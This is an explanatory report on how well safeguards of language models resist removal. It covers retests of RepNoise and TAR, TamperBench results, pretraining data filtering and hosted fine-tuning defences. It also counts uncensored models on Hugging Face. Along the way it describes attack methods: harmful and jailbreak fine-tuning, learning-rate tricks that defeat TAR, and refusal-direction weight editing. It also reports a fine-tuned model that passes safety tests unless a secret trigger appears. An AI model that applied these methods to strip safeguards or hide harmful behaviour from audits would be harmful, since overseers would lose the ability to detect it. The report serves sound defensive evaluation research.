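TAR mainly targeted dangerous knowledge rather than refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without directly asking for hazardous information, and a model that guesses gets about 25%. An early version of the paper reports resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, in tests with up to 26 attacks. A later version claims resistance to 5,000 steps and uses 28 attacks.

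### Retests of RepNoise and TAR

These claims failed an independent check. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the original attacks, with small changes, on the defended models that both groups had released.

The smallest change Qi, Wei and colleagues made to the original RepNoise tests was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times. The original tests had presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. At two of the original learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

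For TAR, they repeated three attacks on a defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct that started at about 25% on the biosecurity questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy only to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score. Each attack lasted 1,000 steps, although TAR was supposed to withstand 5,000. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were probably accurate but came from runs in which the attacker was unlucky.

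Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that when attacks on TAR failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps. They suspect that the resulting jump in the weights damaged the model. Warming up the learning rate for longer and then gradually reducing it largely prevented the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently. TAR's loss was meant to resist attacks throughout fine-tuning, but much of its protection seems to have come from instability at the start.

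LoRA also broke TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main results were averages over all of them, which can hide the attacks that succeed. Suppose 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 65%. The average would be about 28%, and the defence would look nearly perfect even though a real attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

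The results also depended on how the test was given. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers, the model scored over 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version without this weakness, after removing biology material that had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities.

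The second version was much less useful, however. It often responded with gibberish to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it did worse on many unrelated tests:

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers on Sorry-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
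| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last two rows show that the model had also become more willing to answer harmful requests in general. HEx-PHI is the test set developed from the ten-example study. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have undone some of the model's original refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

RepNoise and TAR were both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on unrelated data, which they argue should not bring the information back if it is really gone. But RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, either the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected or a set that taught the model to be obedient. The TAR model's biosecurity score largely recovered after fine-tuning on the data that the defence was supposed to leave alone.

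This is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the models, but not quite proof, because training on related material can also teach a model something new. New learning is a very unlikely explanation for the RepNoise result, since 100 everyday instructions could hardly teach a model how to answer the harmful questions.

Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend narrower claims for these defences rather than dismissing them as worthless, and compare such claims to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 safe has to hold out for 15 minutes against an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools. A tamper-resistance claim in this form would state which attacks it covers and how long the model withstands them, and other researchers could check it.

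### Claimed and measured resistance

The gap between claims and outside tests is found across the field. Casper and colleagues note that research on defences often reports resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they know of from tests by other researchers is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Their comparison mixes two units, examples and steps. With a batch size of 64, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples, so a model that resists "tens of thousands of examples" and one that fails after "several hundred steps" might perform equally well. Hossain and colleagues restate the comparison using steps for both models, which makes the gap look larger. The retest of TAR is clearer because both the claim of 5,000 steps and the successful attacks of 1,000 steps use the same unit.

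Casper and colleagues add that methods that do withstand longer fine-tuning usually make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. TAR is one example.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, is the broadest independent test so far. They attacked 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. Two of the attacks fine-tuned the models on harmless data, one with LoRA and one without. Six used harmful data: full fine-tuning, LoRA, multilingual fine-tuning and three kinds of *jailbreak-tuning*, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it was answering, without changing the weights.

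For each pair of model and attack, the researchers used software to try 40 combinations of training settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. They then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. This avoids the main weakness of the early defence papers, where a defence could look good just because the attack used unsuitable settings.

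At least one attack succeeded on each of the 21 models, and every worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Several of the 21 are pretrained models that never went through the later stages of training, so their high scores are less surprising, and the result for the five defended models matters more.

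One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so the choice of method gave the attacker little advantage. Disturbing the models' internal activity affected the larger ones comparatively little.

The limit on utility loss is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on only 560 questions. An accuracy of 0.45 therefore has a standard error of about 0.02, nearly half the size of a one-tenth drop (0.045), so some trials near the limit may have landed on the wrong side of it. MMLU-Pro also covers only part of a model's usefulness, though it is a reasonable guide to the rest. When it fell by at least a tenth, tests of instruction following, conversation, maths and programming also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases.

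#### The defended models

All five defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose weights the original researchers had released. The undefended model had a worst-case score of 0.88. CRL, a method that trains the model to separate its internal activity for harmful and harmless content, reduced this only to 0.87. It helped somewhat against fine-tuning on harmless data, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

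TAR did best against the worst attack, lowering the StrongREJECT score by 0.12. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Because StrongREJECT partly measures the quality of an answer, some of TAR's lower score may reflect a less capable model rather than a safer one. The test also didn't cover TAR's main claim, which concerned dangerous knowledge, not refusal.

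Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' recommended settings. Booster, CRL and two others changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the harmfulness score was still at least 0.70.

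#### Weaker attacks

This comparison was somewhat unfair to the defences, since the attacker had 40 attempts to find good settings and the defender had none. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against their weakened LoRA attack, which used 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. At a batch size of 16, for example, 64 steps would cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful.

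The tuned defences had some success against the weakened attack. Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These figures are more reliable than those in many defence papers because the researchers searched for new attack settings after tuning the defences. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases.

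Against the full LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82, and someone with the weights has no reason to use the weaker attack. The defences could be more useful against accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes an open model on data containing a few harmful examples. They could also be more useful on a hosted service where the provider limits the training.

#### Larger models and model families

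Larger models were no harder to attack. For the LoRA runs on the two large models, Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples and tried 30 combinations of settings instead of 40:

| Attack | Model family | 8B model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |

A more capable model can write more specific and convincing answers, which would raise its score even if it refused as often as a weaker one. The higher scores of larger models therefore don't show that they lose their refusals more easily.

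The same ambiguity affects a difference between Llama and Qwen. In the Qwen3 family, models given later stages of training were less harmful after an attack than the versions that were only pretrained. For the 4B model, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.76 with the later training and 0.84 without it. In the Llama 3 family, the pretrained versions were less harmful, most clearly in the 1B model.

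The two patterns seem to have different causes. The pretrained and instruction-tuned Llama models refused about equally often after an attack, but the instruction-tuned ones gave better answers. The later-stage Qwen models refused more often and gave worse answers. Only the Qwen result suggests that ordinary safety training can provide some tamper resistance, and the effect was small. The 4B model's worst-case score was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its pretrained version.

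TamperBench covers fine-tuning attacks much more thoroughly than other kinds of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, criticises the field for the same emphasis. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than retraining requires, so resistance to fine-tuning would not be enough to make an open model safe.

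### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

The defences described so far start with a model that has already learned harmful material and try to stop attackers from accessing it. A developer could instead remove the material from the pretraining data. An attacker who disabled the model's refusals would then get poor answers, and would have to teach the model the missing subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and then pretraining language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers took part in the study, says in its overview of AI trends that filtering can be more than ten times as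 effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training.

Restoring the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 305 million tokens of text. An attack on refusal needs far less training. If each of Qi's ten harmful examples had 300 tokens, five epochs would process 15,000 tokens, about one twenty-thousandth of the 305 million. The attacks differ in kind, since restoring knowledge means supplying information rather than changing how the model responds.

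The financial barrier is still low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run of this kind takes about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor and costs around $50. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the figure at about $200. Neither estimate includes the work of collecting suitable text, and some attackers would not know how to do the training.

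The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of security. The Forum post suggests multiplying it by the cost of each step to estimate the attacker's cost. On a small model, each step costs a cent or two, so ten thousand steps cost only $100 to $200. A step on a model a hundred times as large would cost far more, and nobody has shown how the number of steps changes at that scale.

### Filtering in protein models

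In a study AISI published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues measured how this cost changes with model size. They used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The models don't hold conversations or refuse requests, so the study covers only capabilities. Developers often release these models openly, and some already leave viral data out of the training set to make misuse harder.

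The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering worked as intended, and worked better in larger models. It lowered the largest model's score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements, and hardly changed the model's performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any other family.

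The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations:

| Model size (parameters) | Exaflops to restore prediction of viral sequences | Exaflops to restore prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
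| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

At the prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume, 24 exaFLOPs cost about $79. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so an attacker could undo the filtering with at most 0.4% of that computing. The same estimate gives about 13 exaFLOPs for the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The two attacks' totals may be close partly by coincidence, since the models and tasks are so different, but both attacks overcame the defence with less than $100 of computing at these prices.

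Larger models needed more fine-tuning data to undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger models learn faster. The larger models did learn more from each step, but filtering had also set them back further, which outweighed the faster learning. If the trend continues, the data needed could become a serious obstacle to undoing the filtering in much larger models. The evidence for the trend is limited, since the researchers trained each model only once and used a single design.

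The attacker also needs the right data. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training set, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the rest. This suggests that restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could make recovery harder. Most of these sequences are already public, but unpublished ones may be easier to restrict.

One of the study's results also bears on the test for "unlearning" that Qi, Wei and colleagues proposed. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average score for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The filtered model had never seen the viral data, so the improvement must have come from learning the task in general, not from hidden knowledge. It still scored 0.091 below an unfiltered model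 given the same fine-tuning. A model can therefore partly regain an ability from unrelated data even if it never had the missing knowledge. This slightly weakens the evidence for hidden knowledge in the case of TAR, where the data was at least partly about related subjects.

### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering training data protects against a narrow set of risks. It can remove knowledge of a specialised scientific field, but most requests in a refusal test don't depend on such knowledge. Writing a phishing message or a hateful post, for example, takes only ordinary language skills. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering whole fields of science can give durable protection, while filtering for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests does not. A filtered model would probably lose its refusals after ten harmful examples, like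 any other model, and would then answer any harmful request that the filter had not covered.

Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. Breaking into a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as securing it, so a developer who filtered that knowledge out would also make the model worse at defensive work.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Many current systems can search the web for such texts, so an attacker might not need to fine-tune the model. Models that lack the knowledge may search less well than models that have it, as beginners search less well than experts, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Some methods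 added after training stopped the filtered models from using such texts, but these methods were not tamper-resistant, so an attacker with the weights could remove them first.

A defence that costs $80 to undo has relied partly on most people not knowing how to undo it, and the skill required may be falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow attackers down rather than block them. Fine-tuning a biological model used to take time and expertise, but AI systems that write and run code can now do more of that work.

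Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect models that are already public. A developer would have to train a replacement from scratch, and anyone who had kept a copy of the old weights could still use them.

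## Tests of safeguards at hosted fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights can do several things that the developer of an open model cannot:

1. Screen the customer's data and reject or remove harmful examples.
2. Fix the training settings or change the training objective.
3. Mix safety examples into the data.
4. Repair the model after training.
5. Test the finished model before the customer can use it.
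6. Monitor requests and answers once the model is in use.

### Who offers the service, and what they check

OpenAI is leaving the hosted fine-tuning market. Since July 2, 2026, it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It lists only the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning. The last date for new jobs is January 6, 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on January 14, 2027.

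Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and four open-weight models, plus GPT-5 for selected customers. Customers can set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, all of which affect how much refusal a model loses. They must supply at least ten training examples, a number Microsoft describes as too small to noticeably influence a model's responses. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, though Microsoft may be right that ten are too few for a model to learn a task.

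Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and cancels the job if it finds content above a set level of severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful in the same four categories. Customers can't change either threshold.

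Those categories leave out malware and fraud, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data did the most damage. The description dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models customers could fine-tune, so Microsoft may have widened its tests since.

Google also still offers hosted fine-tuning. In December 2025, it documented the service for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and its 2026 tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July 2026, Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommended at least 100 to 500 examples. Google has filters that block harmful answers from its models, but according to its *Safety and content filters*, they don't directly influence how the model behaves, so they can't restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed.

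Other companies sell hosted fine-tuning as well.

### Screening the data

In 2023, ordinary moderation tools missed most openly harmful training data. Qi and colleagues ran three of them on the 100 harmful examples from their largest attack:

| Tool | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

The screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. Perspective and Detoxify were built to detect toxic language, which a politely worded request for malware doesn't contain. GPT-4, which judged each example against the usage policy, gave all 100 the top score for harm, so better screening was already possible, at least for openly harmful data. But neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools flagged any of the ten examples that taught the model to be an obedient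 agent.

Stricter screening also blocks legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in a Microsoft forum question titled *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because of violent content in the training data. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. It already had approval to change the filters on its finished models, but the checks on training data still applied.

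*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that any safeguard that judges training examples or later requests one at a time is fundamentally limited in what it can prevent, so better classifiers can't fully solve the problem.

### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can add its own examples, in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, to whatever the customer uploads. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and three kinds of customer data:

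| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 / 10 / 50 / 100 | 91.8% / 72.1% / 26.4% / 23.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 / 3 / 5 / 10 | 87.3% / 43.3% / 40.0% / 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 / 250 / 500 / 1,000 | 31.8% / 21.8% / 19.7% / 22.1% |

The safety examples helped in every case but never brought the model back to its original level of 1.8%, measured with the system prompt from the first row. Adding more examples eventually made little difference. For Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples worked no better than 250.

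*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents a way to make a few safety examples more effective. The idea comes from *backdoor attacks*, in which someone trains a model to behave differently whenever the input contains a hidden trigger. In the paper's method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, the trigger makes the model safer.

The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens and puts it at the start of each safety example. The customer's examples don't contain it, so the model learns to associate it with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the prompt to every conversation. The tokens are random because a customer might guess a meaningful phrase and train the model to ignore it.

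Wang and colleagues used 11 safety examples against 100 harmful ones. The shares of harmful requests that the models answered without a refusal phrase were:

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Counting refusal phrases is a poor way to measure safety, but harm scores assigned by GPT-4 showed the same pattern. With the defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score fell from 4.86 to 1.73 out of 5. The defence did little to reduce the model's usefulness. Harmful fine-tuning had already lowered its accuracy on a science exam from 82.5% to 69.8%, and the defended model scored 69.2%.

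The test was fairly easy for the defence because the 11 safety examples covered all 11 of the benchmark's categories of harm. A provider can't know in advance which topics an attacker will ask about.

### Removing the examples that do the damage

A content filter looks at what an example says. GradShield, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, published in May 2026, instead estimates what training on the example would do to the model:

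$$\text{score}(x) = \left\langle g\big(\nabla L(x)\big),\ \nabla S \right\rangle$$

Here ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the training penalty on example *x*, and *g* is the optimiser's adjustment of that gradient. *S* is a simple measure of refusal on one harmful test request, equal to the raw score the model gives to "I" as its first word minus the raw score it gives to "Sure". One training step on *x* lowers *S* by roughly the learning rate times the example's score. This applies the one-step equation from the mathematical accounts.

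The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests it. If the model passes, the provider releases it, so jobs with harmless data take almost no extra computation. If it fails, the provider scores every example, removes those with the highest scores, trains again from the original model, and tests both safety and usefulness. The provider can repeat this with a different cut-off and reject the job if no cut-off works.

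Hu and colleagues compared GradShield with older defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The customer's data was 1,000 conversation summaries plus 100 examples of one of three types. Among the older defences were Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and Safe LoRA, which repairs a model after training by moving its LoRA weights towards the direction of the original safety training. The attack success rates were:

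| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Milder harmful examples | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Secret prompt | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Every older defence did badly on at least one type of data. Llama Guard caught most of the openly harmful examples but let many of the obedience examples through. Adding safety examples, with or without the secret prompt, did better on the obedience examples but badly on the openly harmful ones. The last column gives averages over five runs, and some results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for Llama Guard.

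GradShield barely affected the quality of the summaries. On two sets of science questions, it lowered accuracy by two or three points compared with undefended training. It also worked on three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

It worked less well when most of the data was harmful. When half the dataset was harmful, the success rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, the success rate was still 25% after two rounds.

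Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, which adds 25% to a four-epoch job. Including the second training run, which that figure omits, a contaminated job would cost a little more than twice as much as an ordinary one, though a provider could pass the extra cost on to the customer.

The method also depends on an accurate safety test, and Hu and colleagues exclude attacks designed to get past that test. The method may help less with harmless datasets, since Guo and colleagues found that these can break safety even when they contain no examples whose gradients conflict with safety.

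### Limiting how the weights move

A provider that runs the training can also change what the training rewards, as with the objective that protects the first five tokens. AsFT, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, uses the difference between a model's aligned weights and its weights before alignment. That difference defines an *alignment direction*, and the training objective penalises movement in every other direction:

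$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta_\perp \rVert^2$$

*L*_task is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty, Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the protection. An update that moves 3 units along the alignment direction and 4 units at right angles to it would add 16λ to the penalty.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four models to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which 10% were harmful. The shares of harmful answers afterwards were:

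| Model | No defence | Safety examples | Secret prompt | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 18.8% | 30.8% | 26.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 6.0% |

AsFT lowered average accuracy on the news task from 88.3% to 87.8%, a smaller loss than with any other defence in the comparison. It protected less well when Llama-2-7B was trained on maths problems, reducing harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4%. Accuracy was stable for λ up to about 10 and fell at higher values.

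These results come from a weaker attack than the one in the GradShield study. Although both teams took their harmful examples from the same collection and used a similar proportion of them, undefended Llama-2-7B had a 99% attack success rate in Hu's experiment and gave 17.6% harmful answers in Yang's. Hu's learning rate was twice as high, and the tasks and scoring also differed. Yang and colleagues found that safety examples and the secret prompt worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, which could explain why both defenses did poorly in Hu's test with openly harmful data. Each team was also comparing older methods with its own, and had little reason to find the best settings for the older ones.

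The explanation for AsFT is less convincing than its results. Yang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But both values are so close to zero that, in either case, more than 99.99% of the update's squared length is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the penalty applies to nearly all of it.

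AsFT may therefore work mostly by keeping the weights close to where they started. This would also explain why restricting movement *along* the alignment direction had no effect in the paper's experiments, since the weights hardly moved that way anyway. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on distance from the starting weights would show whether the alignment direction matters.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

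After a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can repair it with little additional training, since a single safety example has been enough to restore refusal. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned, and a provider that allows this would have to repeat the repair after every job.

The provider also has to know which models need repair. Testing with a standard list of harmful requests identifies models that have lost refusal by accident, but a determined attacker can train a model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on their ordinary test, but 63.3% when the requests contained a signal that only the attacker would know.

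Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a more flexible test in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the auditor. The auditor can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests that it adapts to what it finds. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides which scores are too high.

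They tested the auditor on eight models from known attacks and five from harmless fine-tuning, with 20 audits of each. All eight attacks used data that passes ordinary content moderation. The shares of audits that detected an attack were:

| What the auditor could use | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard safety test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
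| All the tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

This is a large improvement on a fixed test, though the auditor still missed more than four attacks in ten. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal and the auditor sometimes detected this.

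Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks. At these rates, the auditor would flag about 56 attacks and 999 harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The provider could use the audit to choose jobs for closer review, but automatically rejecting flagged jobs would mostly affect honest customers.

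Random variation makes a fixed pass mark unfair as well. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated training on the same data can give different safety scores, so a model close to the pass mark could pass or fail by chance. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests although an earlier one trained with the same data, settings and seed had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this, so the cause was probably a fault or a change in the tests rather than random variation.

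### Combining the safeguards

No single safeguard in these studies works against every kind of data, which is a good reason to use several. But the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, because an attacker can design a dataset with all the checks in mind. A filter on training data and a filter on answers also share a weakness if both look at one item at a time. Combining checks therefore helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated, in which case three checks that each missed half of all attacks would together miss only one in eight.

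The most useful layer to add is therefore one that uses evidence the existing layers don't. For example, the audits by Egler and colleagues caught more than half of a set of attacks that content moderation would have let through. GradShield and Llama Guard might also work well together, because GradShield measures a training example's effect on the model and Llama Guard classifies its content, but Hu and colleagues tested them separately.

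Monitoring is the last layer of protection, and it can work no matter how the model lost its refusals. By default, Microsoft checks both the requests sent to the OpenAI models it hosts and the models' answers, and blocks those above a severity threshold. Customers can configure these filters, but not the tests Microsoft runs before deployment. A provider could reasonably require stricter filters for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

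A provider can also learn from failed attempts, whereas the developer of an open model never sees them. But looking for patterns across a customer's jobs requires keeping records, and businesses often upload confidential data. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its safety evaluations and records only whether the customer may deploy the model. That protects customers' privacy, but it leaves little to examine if someone later suspects that a series of jobs was an attack.

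## Observation of released models and developers' risk assessments

Like researchers, hobbyists and small teams remove refusals from open-weight models, and many upload the results to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. These uploads show that removal is common outside the laboratory, but they don't show what people do with the models afterwards. Estimating how much harm a modified model could do requires testing its abilities.

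### Counting modified models

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many were still there in November, when the newsletter Transformer published the article.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also counted models by searching the site's model names, tags and descriptions for keywords. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) counted only models whose weights someone had edited directly.

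| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Directly edited models |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Anything matching a long list of keywords |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Directly edited models |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with tags for removed safeguards |

Only the first and third rows count the same thing, and they show a tenfold rise. The apparent fall after September 2025 comes from differences in counting method. Sokhansanj's keywords, for example, included "roleplay", which needn't have anything to do with safeguards. The 8,608 entries also represent fewer than 8,608 different models. One account hosted 1,593 of them, and the busiest accounts seem to specialise in converting models to run on different hardware.

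The models in the 2025 study had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular, unmodified Qwen model. Sokhansanj warns that download counts can overstate or understate the number of users. Someone who rents a fresh computer for each session may download the same model every time, while a copy passed from one person to another isn't counted. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, so removing a few accounts could disrupt distribution, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

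All of these counts depend on labels, so they miss models whose refusals weakened by accident during fine-tuning on harmless data. The people who fine-tuned those models had no reason to label them and may not know about the change.

The labels seem to match how the models behave. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Some of the gap may come from differences between model families, because the 20 models came from different families and most were not compared with their unmodified originals.

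### Fine-tuned models and edited models

Most of the models in these counts are probably not products of harmful fine-tuning. NPR cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, which found that directly edited models on Hugging Face outnumber those changed by all other methods. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activity can control refusal. Direct editing builds on this finding by changing the weights, without any training, so that the model no longer produces activity along that direction.

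Direct editing also seems to damage the model less than fine-tuning does. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI used both methods to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 models, then asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples lowered the rated quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the smallest losses in the largest models. Direct editing left the quality almost unchanged.

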